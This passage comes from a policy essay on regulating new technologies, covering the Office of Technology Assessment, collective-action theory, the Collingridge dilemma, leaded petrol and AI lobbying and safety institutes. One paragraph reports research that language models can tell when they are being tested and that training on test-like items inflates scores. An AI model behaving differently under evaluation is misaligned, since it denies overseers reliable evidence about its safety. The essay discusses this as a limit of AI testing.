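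Outsiders noticed the tight control early. Kellman (1974), in *Assessing Technology for Policy Makers*, quotes one observer's view that Congress's power centres did not want "technology assessors running loose on Capitol Hill". The board reviewed every result and decided how to present it to the committee that had requested the assessment. Kellman advised environmentalists not to treat OTA as their advocate inside government, because he thought a neutral OTA would be more useful to them.

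Russell Peterson, a former governor of Delaware who became the office's second director, tried to make it more independent of Congress. He wrote his own list of priorities for future studies, much as the Academy had recommended, and wanted the office to bring outside ideas to Congress. The board disliked this approach. Peterson left after about a year to run the National Audubon Society, a conservation group, and Kunkle writes that the office was nearly eliminated.

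John Gibbons, a physicist, ran OTA from 1979 to 1993. He ended its cost overruns, surveyed committees every year about what they needed, and presented the office as a reliable servant of Congress. OTA did well in this role. Its annual funding grew from $2 million in 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995, and it produced about 750 publications in all, according to the Congressional Research Service.

In 1995 a new Republican majority wanted to shrink government and began with Congress's own staff. Ron Packard, the Republican in charge of the House spending bill for Congress, said that other congressional agencies did "the same thing" as OTA. Some Republicans disagreed, including Henry Hyde, who supported a plan to cut the office's budget by about a third and move what remained into the Congressional Research Service. The Senate Appropriations Committee objected that the merger would harm the research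 service, and Congress closed OTA instead.

### Whether weakness protected the office

Advisers without power can justify their existence by changing what legislators do, but the evidence that the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) did so is weaker than its reputation suggests. The Congressional Research Service credits OTA's assessments with helping to shape laws on national security, energy, the environment and health care, but only in general terms. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, a web page that OTA prepared as its own memorial, mentions "many items of legislation", but OTA was not a disinterested source.

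In 1983 OTA reviewed research on polygraph tests and concluded that the evidence did not establish their validity for screening employees. Five years later Congress barred most private employers from using them. The report gave supporters of the ban a scientific argument from Congress's own experts. But trade unions had also wanted a ban, so it is unclear whether it would have passed without OTA.

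Staying out of policy arguably kept OTA alive for as long as it lasted. It came closest to closure in its early years, when Peterson tried to make it more assertive, and it prospered when Gibbons did the opposite. Its reputation for fairness also helped it survive a serious fight over its sceptical 1984 study of President Reagan's plan for a ballistic missile shield. The administration accused OTA of revealing defence secrets, but the charge did not hold up. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, called the study politically biased, yet in the same paper it praised OTA's quality controls and said that Congress needed such an office. Even Packard, while closing OTA, admitted that it had "done a good job".

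But OTA was still accused of bias, even though it had no power. The journalist Donald Lambro complained in 1980 that its reports always matched Senator Kennedy's opinions, and Senator Jesse Helms was still attacking its work on missile defence in 1988. Lester Jayson, who ran Congress's research service, had predicted this in 1970, when he told Daddario's subcommittee that on matters of great importance people would see bias in "the most objective of statements". The Academy had assumed that people would trust an assessor who could not block anything, but a finding that a missile shield probably won't work threatens a very large budget whether or not its author has a veto.

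After the missile dispute, OTA largely avoided contentious subjects. By 1995 its work looked more like the research service's, which made OTA easier to dismiss as redundant. Kunkle argued a few months before the closure that the new majority would abolish OTA for meddling if it claimed a larger role in policy, but that if OTA claimed only to supply timely information, the majority could say it already had an agency for that.

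The lack of binding power also made OTA easy to close. No company held an OTA licence or relied on an OTA rule, so nobody's legal position changed when the office shut. Congress only had to stop funding the office, whereas abolishing the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 had required it to decide who would license reactors next. Congress never repealed the 1972 law, and in 2019 the House voted $6 million to revive the office, but the final spending act left the money out.

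Even so, OTA's lack of binding powers does not explain its closure. Congress abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board in the 1980s, although the board had been given binding powers over American airlines' routes and fares. Three other agencies that advise Congress and do not regulate companies survived 1995: the Congressional Research Service, the Congressional Budget Office and the General Accounting Office.

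The difference may lie in whom they served. Any member of Congress could ask the research service a question, whereas OTA took requests only from committee chairmen and its own board. Its studies were also slow. Participants in a 2018 workshop at Georgetown University said that a report could take 18 months or more, and Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, complained that too many had arrived after Congress had decided. Most members had probably never asked OTA for anything, so they had little reason to fight for it.

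Congress still wanted some technology assessment, and from 2002 it asked the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office, or GAO) to do some of it. GAO had produced 16 assessments by 2019. It then set up a science and technology team and planned to expand it from 49 analysts to 140, close to OTA's old staff limit of 143.

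## Who gains and who pays when no disaster has happened

The industrialists who attacked the OTA bill as regulation in disguise were wrong about the bill, but they had good reason to be watchful. If an early warning led to new rules, companies like theirs would have to pay for them.

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a few companies facing such a cost usually organise better than the public that would benefit. Suppose a safety rule would cost each of five firms $20 million a year and be worth $2 a year to each of 100 million people. The public would gain $200 million a year, twice what the firms would lose. But each firm would pay lobbyists $1 million to stop the rule, while hardly anyone would spend an afternoon writing to a legislator for $2. People would also get the benefit whether or not they helped win it, so even those who want the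 rule can leave the work to others.

The imbalance is worse when the benefit is avoiding a disaster. The $2 benefit per person might represent 20 lives saved among the 100 million people, with each life valued at $10 million. Those 20 people would have an excellent reason to organise, but none of them can know in advance that they are the ones who would be saved.

The political scientist James Q. Wilson built on this idea in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) by sorting policies according to whether their costs and benefits are spread widely or concentrated in a small group.

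| Who pays | Who benefits | Wilson's name for the politics | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people | Most people | Majoritarian | Public pensions |
| Most people | A few | Client | Price supports for farmers |
| A few | A few | Interest-group | Laws on disputes between unions and employers |
| A few | Most people | Entrepreneurial | Safety standards for cars |

Preventive safety regulation usually falls in the last row. Wilson called its politics entrepreneurial because someone has to take up the cause on behalf of an unorganised public. The lawyer Ralph Nader did this for car safety with his 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and in March 1966 its president apologised to a Senate subcommittee. Tens of thousands of Americans had been dying on the roads every year, but the affair gave newspapers a villain to write about, and Congress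 passed a car-safety law within six months.

### What a disaster changes

After a disaster, victims and their families know who they are and can organise. When Elixir Sulfanilamide killed a six-year-old girl in Tulsa in 1937, her mother wrote to President Roosevelt. Until then, drug reformers had been arguing mostly about people who might be harmed one day.

After a disaster, voters tend to think another is more likely, even if experts have learned little new about the risk. News coverage makes a legislator's vote easier to notice, and she now has to defend doing nothing.

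Companies may oppose regulation less after a disaster, because customers leave careful firms along with careless ones. Large American meatpackers accepted federal inspection in 1906, after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* had disgusted the public. But they fought a proposal to charge them for the inspections, and Congress paid for the inspectors out of taxes.

### How opponents help to design an agency

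The meatpackers' success over fees fits Terry Moe's wider argument in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989) that companies that cannot stop a new agency can often still bargain over its design. According to Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of graduate students' notes with quotations from the work, he thought opponents ask for rights to present evidence, appeal and delay, "objective" assessments of each decision's effects, and ways for politicians to intervene.

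Moe thought an agency's supporters weaken it too. They fear that a hostile government will one day run the agency, so they restrict it with detailed instructions they would not choose on technical grounds. He concluded that "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective", and illustrated the argument with three US regulators from the early 1970s.

Wikisum quotes Moe as saying that the structure of the Consumer Product Safety Commission was "a means of political attack and defense". One result was a costly requirement to contract out the drafting of safety rules. Congress dropped that requirement in 1981 but also told the commission to rely on industry's voluntary standards wherever they would reduce the risk enough and most firms would probably follow them.

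Business and labour unions both shaped OSHA, the workplace-safety agency. Moe blamed business for splitting responsibility among several bodies. Congress created a separate research institute and an independent commission to hear employers' appeals. Unions wanted provisions that would force a reluctant agency to act. The law required OSHA to adopt existing industry standards quickly, and it adopted thousands at once, including one on the shape of toilet seats that critics mocked for years.

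President Nixon created the Environmental Protection Agency in 1970 by reorganising existing offices. Congress then passed statutes that set the agency many deadlines and let citizens sue when it missed them. Moe called the result a confusing mixture of what presidents and Congress each wanted.

All three agencies nevertheless received binding powers, so Moe's cases show how opponents weaken a regulator but not how they limit one to giving advice. Opponents may be able to bargain for more before a disaster, when the public is less attentive, but these cases don't test that. McCubbins gives a reason to expect it, since legislators risk little by ignoring scattered groups that take no part in an agency's proceedings and rarely become an electoral force.

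### A legislator with three choices

An invented example shows how these pressures could lead to an advisory body. Imagine a legislator with the deciding vote on a new technology. She can do nothing, set up an institute to study it, or create an agency to license it. She gives each option a political score:

score = 1,000 × perceived risk × public attention × share of the risk removed − cost of industry opposition

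Perceived risk is how likely voters think a disaster is before the next election. Public attention is the share of voters who would notice how the legislator voted. Voters think the institute would remove 20% of the risk and the licensing agency 80%. Industry's opposition lowers her score by 1 point if she backs the institute and normally by 30 if she backs licensing. If she does nothing, her score is zero.

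| Situation (all numbers invented) | Perceived risk | Public attention | Industry cost of licensing | Score: institute | Score: licensing | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly anyone is watching | 10% | 3% | 30 | −0.4 | −27.6 | Nothing |
| Some public concern | 10% | 10% | 30 | 1 | −22 | Institute |
| Intense concern, no disaster | 10% | 50% | 30 | 9 | 10 | Licensing |
| After a disaster | 30% | 60% | 30 | 35 | 114 | Licensing |
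| Some concern, but industry mostly accepts licensing | 10% | 10% | 5 | 1 | 3 | Licensing |

With perceived risk at 10% and the usual industry opposition, she chooses the institute when attention is between 5% and about 48%, because it earns her some credit and companies barely object. Below that range she does nothing, and above it she chooses licensing. If a disaster raises perceived risk to 30%, she chooses licensing once attention passes about 16%.

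The option of an institute also makes licensing harder to get. If her only choices were licensing and nothing, attention of 37.5% would be enough for her to choose licensing. The institute's findings could undo this effect by alarming people. If they raised perceived risk from 10% to 13%, she would choose licensing over the institute once attention reached about 37%.

The example depends heavily on the assumption that companies fight licensing much harder than they fight research. It also leaves out the committee chairs, party leaders and presidents who can block a bill that a majority of legislators would support.

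### Whether voters reward prevention

Politicians would have more reason to act early if voters rewarded them for it. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested whether voters did so in the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared the vote for the president's party in each county with federal spending there over the previous three years, separating disaster relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control. They followed the same counties over time and accounted for national swings in each election.

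Increasing relief spending from $1 to $10 per person raised the vote share of the president's party by about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Even the top of its 95% confidence interval was only about 15% of the estimate for relief.

Voters ignored preparedness even though it worked. Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on it prevented about $7 of damage within one four-year election cycle and about $15 in total, after allowing for interest and for the projects wearing out. These are averages, and the next project funded might prevent less damage per dollar. Still, between 1985 and 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million a year on preparedness.

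Voters gave no more credit for preparedness projects that the government began and finished within a single presidential term than for other preparedness projects. Benefits that arrive after the president has left office therefore don't seem to explain why voters overlook preparedness. Voters seemed to respond instead to who received the money. Relief won votes when it went directly to individuals, while relief for shared purposes, such as clearing debris, had no measurable effect.

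That last result weakens the study's support for the political explanation. Regulation is a shared benefit too, so voters may give politicians little credit for it even after a disaster. The study measured voters' reactions to presidents' spending and did not look at votes on regulation. It is good evidence that voters give politicians little credit for prevention, but legislators who regulate after a disaster may be trying to avoid blame rather than win credit.

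### Why legislators sometimes delegate more when they know less

Epstein and O'Halloran (1999), in *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers*, found that US legislators tended to delegate more on subjects they understood poorly, which one might not expect if they feared handing power to experts. The study measured how much discretion 257 important US laws passed between 1947 and 1992 gave to the president and federal agencies.

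A law's discretion score is the share of its main provisions that delegated authority, reduced in proportion to how many of 14 kinds of constraint the law contained, such as spending limits, public hearings and rights of appeal. For example, a law that delegated authority in 40% of its main provisions and contained seven of the 14 constraints would score 20%. The average score was 18%, and 25 of the laws delegated nothing.

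Epstein and O'Halloran found that laws from committees that held more hearings gave agencies more discretion. They used frequent hearings as a sign that a subject required a lot of information. The result held after they allowed for divided government and for committees whose views differed from those of the rest of their party. Agencies can employ experts, run tests and act on what they learn without asking Congress to pass another law. In *Deliberate Discretion*, Huber and Shipan likewise expect legislators to leave more to officials as a subject becomes more technical.

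Airline safety fits the political explanation especially poorly. Epstein and O'Halloran point out that passengers are scattered and badly organised, while the airlines that pay for regulation are organised and politically active. Yet they argue that legislators would rather delegate airline safety, because they get little credit when planes land safely and intense scrutiny when one crashes. Legislators who want someone else to take the blame therefore have a reason to create an agency before a crash.

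The two accounts can both be right because discretion is different from coercive power. The law article *Dimensions of Delegation* treats them as separate dimensions of any grant of authority. The 1970 ban on cigarette advertising on television and radio scored zero for discretion because Congress had made the decision itself, but broadcasters still had to obey it. A 1965 law on health research facilities, which mainly provided grants, scored 93%. An institute that chooses its own research topics has wide discretion but no power over anyone. Legislators can therefore respond to a difficult subject by trusting experts to study it while refusing to let them issue orders.

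Legislators sometimes grant discretion and coercive power together. A 1969 law scored 100% for giving the president more freedom over how to select men for the military draft, one of the most coercive powers a government has. The study therefore doesn't show that legislators grant wide discretion only for harmless tasks.

It also covers only laws that passed, so it cannot show how often legislators faced with a poorly understood danger chose to do nothing. And a subject can be technical without the danger itself being in doubt. Gersen's example of uncertainty about policy is whether requiring automatic seat belts or similar devices would reduce road deaths. Legislators might not have known the answer, but they knew that cars killed people. With a new technology, they may doubt that there is any harm to prevent.

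### AI companies, voters and money

AI companies are the kind of organised interest that Olson described, and they have used their position to influence policy. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, lobbied the Trump administration for months. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers.

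AI industry money has also gone into elections. Leading the Future, a political committee that supports light regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the state's RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Most legislators elsewhere must have seen that sponsoring a similar bill could make them targets too.

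In a Gallup survey in spring 2025, however, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant AI developed more slowly. But respondents gave up nothing by saying so, and for years few Americans chose a candidate because of AI.

That may have changed by the elections of November 2026. According to Lau and colleagues, more than half of the voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Because the poll combined AI with data centres, the large computing sites that AI companies are building across the country, it doesn't show how many voters were concerned about an AI disaster. If all of them were, the legislator in the invented example would choose licensing. But people who live beside a data centre, or who blame one for their electricity bills, already know that it harms them.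 Politicians could satisfy many of them with rules on land and power, without regulating AI models.

Some AI companies have asked for regulation, which the simple model also fails to predict. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to senators that a new agency should license the most powerful models. Anthropic endorsed California's AI transparency bill in September 2025, and in February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Business leaders outside the AI laboratories have made stronger demands. Lau and colleagues report that one group of them, the Leadership Now Project, wants the government to be able to halt the release of models that pose a catastrophic risk.

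Companies may ask for regulation because they are worried about the technology, as some of their staff clearly are, but they also have commercial reasons. A large developer can afford compliance costs that would hurt a smaller rival. That advantage would make AI licensing closer to Wilson's client politics. One national law may also be cheaper to follow than many state laws, and a careful company may fear that a careless one will turn the public against the whole industry.

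Looking at which powers a company supports is more useful than guessing at its motives. A developer that already publishes safety plans loses little by supporting a duty to publish them, whereas a licensing agency could stop it from selling its next model. Companies also change their positions. In May 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

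Even so, disagreement among companies makes binding powers easier to pass. In the invented example, licensing beats the institute even with public attention at only 10%, provided the political penalty from industry opposition falls below 7 points. With money on both sides, AI regulation looks more like Wilson's interest-group politics, in which legislators can find organised allies whichever way they vote.

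Scandal can also weaken a company's influence without any physical disaster. In October 2026 The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials considered a woman close to Huang to be a Chinese intelligence asset. According to Lau and colleagues, the Commerce Department then issued a rule to address a loophole through which Chinese developers had rented restricted chips abroad, and members of both parties pushed for tighter export controls in the annual defence bill. But these controls concern national security and would not give any official power over the safety of an American AI model.

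From January 2027, Democrats will control both chambers of Congress under a Republican president. In Epstein and O'Halloran's data, divided government reduced agencies' discretion by about four percentage points, more than a fifth of the average. If the pattern holds, any AI law that passes will probably spell out more of the rules and leave fewer decisions to an agency. Such a law could still bind companies tightly, but President Trump would have to sign it or Congress would have to override his veto.

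## Regulating before the effects are known: the Collingridge dilemma

Even a legislator who faced no lobbying might hesitate to impose binding rules on an industry before anyone knew what harm it would do. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, governments can still change its course, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are clear, control "has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Later writers named this the Collingridge dilemma.

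One of Collingridge's examples was the motor car. Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* that changing how people built and used cars would have been easy in 1908, but nobody could have predicted air pollution, the effects of lead in petrol or the strain on oil supplies. Decades later the effects were obvious, but so many other things depended on the car that it was hard to change. Collingridge called this entrenchment, meaning that changing one developed technology requires changing many others that have grown up around it.

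### The case for studying first

The dilemma gives legislators a respectable argument for starting with an advisory body. A binding rule needs a standard that officials can measure and courts can apply. While a technology is new, nobody knows which measurement best tracks the danger, so an early standard may be wrong. It can also last, because companies spend money to comply with it and legislators turn to other business. An advisory body can study the technology without committing anyone to a bad rule, and the legislature can act once it knows what to require.

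This argument depends on the legislature still being able to act later, and on a body without binding powers being able to learn enough in the meantime. It also doesn't account for bad advice, which can last as long as a bad rule. Collingridge gave the example of Robert Kehoe, the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s. According to Genus and Stirling, Kehoe's findings came to determine an incorrect limit for safe exposure.

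Still, governments have often regulated late and managed reasonably well. Edward Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks* (2016), points out that a new technology often does harm in a familiar way, such as by giving off a known pollutant. Americans put millions of dirty cars on the road before they began to clean them up, but regulation eventually caught up. Regulators had much more trouble when scientists had yet to discover how a product did harm. Industry was already using chlorofluorocarbons widely when chemists worked out in the 1970s that they could destroy the ozone layer. Parson adds that catching up counts as success only if nature does not suddenly collapse in the meantime.

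### Collingridge's remedy

Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he held that people can never prove a decision right in advance and can only find and correct their mistakes. He therefore recommended decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that mistakes can be found quickly and cheaply, do little damage and cost little to undo.

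Collingridge applied the same idea to the technologies themselves. He preferred to keep several alternatives available, and he distrusted projects with long lead times, large units, high capital costs and a need for specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power and the US space shuttle. He also described how forecasts can entrench a technology. Electricity planners build extra power stations in case demand grows, consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, and the resulting growth in demand seems to confirm the forecast.

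Collingridge's advice to keep options open gives little support to simply waiting. He worried that options disappear as a technology spreads, and companies' investments can close them off while a government waits. His remedy favours early measures that are cheap and reversible. It counts against both detailed rules that nobody can amend and leaving an industry alone until the evidence is complete. An advisory body supplies only half of what he wanted, because it can discover a mistake but cannot correct it.

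Croy objects that flexibility costs money and that nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some prediction. If people in 1908 could not foresee smog, they could not have budgeted for monitoring it either. The mistakes that flexibility guards against may also turn out to be trivial. Croy answers that prediction comes in degrees, and that developers should keep at least some correctable options open while they know very little. This seems right, and it means legislators need at least a rough estimate of how likely the harm is and how quickly they could lose the ability to prevent it.

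### When waiting is the better choice

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new technology has a 20% chance of causing harm of 100, and a rule to reduce the harm costs 5. If the government imposes the rule now, officials have to guess at the right standard, and the rule prevents half the harm. If they first learn whether the danger is real, they impose a rule only if it is, and their better rule prevents 80% of the harm. But with probability *q*, the government loses control while it waits, and a real danger then does its full harm.

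Acting now costs 5 for the rule plus 0.2 × 50 for the remaining harm, or 15 in expectation. Waiting costs nothing if there is no danger. If the danger is real, waiting costs 25 when the government has kept control (5 for the rule and 20 for the remaining harm) and 100 when it has not. The expected cost of waiting is therefore:

0.2 × [25 × (1 − *q*) + 100 × *q*] = 5 + 15*q*

Waiting is cheaper only if *q* is below two thirds. The threshold changes with the probability of harm:

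| Probability that the danger is real | Expected cost of acting now | Expected cost of waiting | Waiting is cheaper if *q* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 2.5 + 7.5*q* | 100% |
| 20% | 15 | 5 + 15*q* | 67% |
| 40% | 25 | 10 + 30*q* | 50% |
| 100% | 55 | 25 + 75*q* | 40% |

The government has less to gain from waiting as the danger becomes more likely, because it will probably need a rule anyway. But even when the danger is certain, waiting is better if *q* is below 40%, because the later rule works much better than the early one.

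The value of *q* depends on how long it takes to learn. Suppose the government has a 10% chance of losing control in each year it waits. If learning takes 12 years, *q* is about 72% and waiting costs 15.8, so the government should act now. A power to compel information could reverse that conclusion. If companies had to hand over test results and accident reports, officials might learn in six years what would otherwise take 12. Then *q* would fall to about 47% and the cost of waiting to 12.0. Waiting would be better if the reporting duty itself cost less than about 3.

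The power to require reports is itself binding, so people who think it is too early to set safety standards still have a reason to support giving a body created before a disaster at least that power.

The calculation so far treats the early rule as permanent. Suppose instead that officials could always replace it with the better one, at a further cost of 5, if the danger proved real. The expected cost of acting now would then be only 10, and waiting would be better only if *q* were below one third. Following Collingridge's advice to keep decisions correctable therefore strengthens the case for early rules, at least where governments can revise them. Chinese regulators revise their AI rules often, whereas amending a US statute is slow and difficult.

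In practice nobody knows *q*, and the companies that would pay for an early rule have a reason to give a low estimate.

### How leaded petrol escaped regulation

Supporters of an advisory body usually expect rules to follow if it finds a danger. Critics reply that advice may be the only result, as happened in the United States with leaded petrol. Companies began selling it in February 1923 because its lead additive stopped engines from knocking.

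By 1925 about a dozen workers who made the additive tetraethyl lead had died, some of them after violent hallucinations. The makers suspended sales that May, and the US Surgeon General called a conference and then appointed seven experts to study the risk to the public. Howell, Chesley and colleagues (1926), in *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health*, found "no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded petrol, provided that proper regulations controlled its distribution and use. But they had studied few people for a short time, and they warned that longer exposure might still cause chronic disease. They urged the government to continue the investigation with public money.

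The Public Health Service never did this research. Needleman and Gee recount in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that the service recommended a limit on the amount of additive per gallon. The Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, quickly agreed to the limit, and this removed the pressure for regulation. For the next 40 years, Ethyl and General Motors conducted and paid for all studies of the additive.

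Kehoe ran a laboratory that the industry had founded. In his early studies he found lead in workers he had classed as unexposed, and concluded that lead was natural and could not be very harmful. But those men worked in the same plant as the exposed workers, so they had probably absorbed lead there too.

Meanwhile leaded petrol became entrenched. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission, which did have binding powers, ordered competitors to stop criticising it and declared it "entirely safe" to the public's health. By 1937 at least 70% of American petrol contained the additive. The United States began to phase out leaded petrol only in the 1970s.

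Leaded petrol fits poorly with the idea that disasters produce strong regulators, because workers had already died when the federal government settled for advice. A power to ban it probably would not have changed the outcome in 1926, since the experts found no grounds for a ban. The government mainly lacked independent evidence in the decades that followed.

According to the proceedings of the 1925 conference, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson pointed out that the Surgeon General could neither permit nor forbid leaded petrol, and needed a special act of Congress even to spend public money on an investigation. He wanted Congress to give some branch of government at least the authority to investigate and advise. A secure research budget and a right to the companies' data might have ended the industry's monopoly on the evidence much sooner.

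### Precaution, irreversible harm and bad rules

At the same conference, a doctor who had treated some of the poisoned workers argued that companies should withhold leaded petrol until someone had shown conclusively that it was not poisonous. This argument was an early version of the precautionary principle, the rule that lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone protection against serious harm.

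Governments adopted a weak form of the precautionary principle in the Rio Declaration of 1992. This form concerns serious or irreversible damage to the environment and calls only for cost-effective measures. EU law also makes the principle a basis of environmental policy. A stronger form, from a 1998 conference at Wingspread, Wisconsin, puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry on the risky activity. Kyler (2026), in *Humanity must adopt safeguards on AI before it gets out of control*, quotes the Wingspread wording and wants governments to apply it to AI.

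The weak form is an argument against refusing to act without proof, but it does not settle the choice in the invented example. If *q* is low, the early rule is not the most cost-effective measure available, and the legislator can reasonably wait. The strong form favours acting now because it amounts to licensing.

Precaution against one danger can increase another if people turn to a more harmful alternative. Fear of nuclear accidents, for example, can keep coal plants running. Parson cites a United Nations estimate that the Chernobyl accident of 1986 will eventually cause about 4,000 deaths from cancer, besides the roughly 35 people who died soon after it. He compares this with an estimate that pollution from American coal plants killed 13,200 people in 2010 alone.

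Irreversible harm strengthens the case for acting early, though perhaps less than one might expect. If the harm in the example were 1,000 and the rule still cost 5, waiting would be better only if *q* were below about 40%, so a government with a 30% chance of losing control would still do better to wait. People who think no improvement in a rule could justify an extra risk of human extinction would reject this method.

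They could also raise a stronger practical objection, that waiting works only if warning signs arrive before the harm does. If the disaster is the first clear evidence, officials learn too late to prevent it, and *q* is close to 100%.

Governments can sometimes pause an activity while they learn about it. After gene splicing began in the early 1970s, scientists halted some experiments, assessed the risks and then resumed under tighter laboratory rules. Such a pause keeps *q* from rising. But Parson notes that research is unusually easy to control, because much of it depends on public funding and takes place within a small community. Rival companies with products to sell have much less reason to stop together.

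Opponents of early regulation worry more about locking in a bad rule. In the example, an early rule that prevented only a fifth of the harm would have an expected cost of 21, compared with 20 for doing nothing. *The Goldilocks zone of governing technology* (2025) similarly criticises the EU's AI Act for relying on risk categories that presume legislators can define the danger in advance.

Legislators can reduce the risk of lock-in by giving a rule an expiry date or letting an agency revise it. Parson favours early controls that officials can tighten or loosen as they learn, and would delegate more decisions to technical experts. He concedes that this would move power away from elected politicians and raise hard questions about how companies could appeal. Legislators would also have to delegate most on the subjects they understand least, which the research on congressional delegation suggests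 they sometimes do.

### How writers on AI use the dilemma

AI has some of the features that Parson associates with hard-to-manage risks. The term covers many different systems, so a rule for "AI" may restrict harmless products and miss dangerous ones. Much of the risk also depends on how people choose to use a system after its release. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, a 2026 article on AI policy, adds what scholars call the pacing problem, in which legal institutions change more slowly than technology. It reports that many risks of generative AI became apparent only after the systems were in wide use.

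Some writers conclude that governments should first acquire the means to find out more. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that demanding too much evidence before regulating leads governments to neglect certain risks. They note that defenders of tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s also used calls for evidence to delay regulation. They think AI regulation should first aim to help people identify and study the risks. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), which covers AI that controls robots and other machines, argues that states should be able to see where companies are using such systems before the disruption becomes entrenched.

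Others use the dilemma to argue for preparing before there is any proof of a problem. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) applies it to the possibility that AI systems will become conscious, and recommends building institutions now, while both the institutions and the systems are still easy to change. This is a good argument for employing some experts but a weak one for imposing duties on companies, because nobody yet knows what those duties should be.

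It is also unclear who would decide when a government had learned enough to act. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) lists the lack of a single body that can form an expert consensus as one difficulty of regulating AI. Without such a body, each side can keep citing its own experts.

How fast a government loses control also differs from one AI product to another. A company that runs a model on its own computers can change or withdraw it within hours. If the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, thousands of people may copy them, and nobody can recall the copies. A government could therefore reasonably wait to regulate many hosted services but act early on the release of dangerous weights. But hosted models can also become entrenched as businesses start to depend on them, and the data centres that run them have most of the features Collingridge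 distrusted, including high capital costs and specialised infrastructure.

### Whether AI tests can support binding limits

If AI is too broad a category to regulate as a whole, governments could limit particular capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. According to *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of Matthijs Maas's book on global AI governance, Maas prefers to focus on capabilities because bans on AI techniques do not correspond closely to harms. But a legal limit on a capability requires a reliable way to measure it.

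Car-safety officials can set a pass mark for crash tests because they can specify the speed, barrier and dummy, and another laboratory can repeat the crash. AI testing in 2026 does not yet provide a comparable basis for one. The result depends heavily on the instructions, software tools and time that testers give the model, and also on how many attempts they make. If a model completes a dangerous task in 1% of attempts, testers have about a 10% chance of seeing it succeed at least once in ten attempts, and about a 95% chance in 300. A criminal may be willing to make more attempts than the testers did.

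Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) showed that leading models of the time could distinguish records of tests from records of ordinary use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. If a developer trains its model on questions that resemble the official test, a good score no longer predicts safe behaviour elsewhere. Some legislators have instead based a developer's duties on the amount of computing power used in training, which is easier to check but only loosely related to danger.

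These weaknesses are a good reason not to declare a model safe just because it scored below a fixed threshold, but a much weaker reason to avoid binding powers altogether. A test can prove that a model has a flaw even when it cannot prove that the model has none. Once AISI's testers have shown that a safeguard fails, an official would not need a general theory of AI safety to order the developer to repair it. Duties to report incidents, keep records and give testers access do not require a pass mark either.

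*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends that policymakers use evidence from simulations, deliberate attacks on models and historical experience, and not rely only on harms that have already happened. Testers can improve simulations and attacks only by working on the most capable models, and companies can refuse them access, as AISI found with Mythos 5.1. A government that waits until the tests are mature to grant the power to demand access may therefore delay their development.

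## Bodies created without a statute: the AI safety institutes

AISI could not make Anthropic hand over Mythos 5.1 because no law entitled it to test any company's model. British ministers set up the institute in 2023 without a statute, and US officials created its American counterpart the same way. A government can do this in weeks because it already has offices, staff and money, but it can only give a new body powers that the government itself already holds. In 2023 neither government had a general power to inspect AI models or stop their release.

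### What presidents create on their own

Governments often create public bodies without a statute. *Agencies by Presidential Design* (William Howell and David Lewis, 2002) covers 425 US agencies created between 1946 and 1995. Presidents and their subordinates created more than half of them without a new statute, through executive orders, orders by cabinet secretaries, and reorganisation plans. Congress could block reorganisation plans but did not have to pass them as ordinary laws.

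Howell and Lewis compared agencies on features that make them harder for a president to control, such as a place outside the cabinet departments or fixed terms for their leaders. Agencies that the executive created were significantly less protected from presidential control than those Congress created. Presidents also created more agencies when Congress found it harder to legislate.

Independence from the president seems to help an agency survive. In separate work, Lewis found that 62% of the agencies founded since 1946 had disappeared by the late 1990s, often after a change in political control, and that the more independent ones tended to last longer. A body that a president creates alone is therefore likely to be easy for the next president to redirect or close.

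The study measured independence rather than legal force, so it doesn't show that agencies created without a statute can only advise. President Nixon created the Drug Enforcement Administration through a reorganisation plan in 1973, for example, and its agents can arrest people. But Congress had already passed the drug laws they enforce, and Nixon only moved their enforcement to a new agency. A president or prime minister who wanted an AI regulator in 2023 had few existing laws for it to enforce.

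### How the two institutes began

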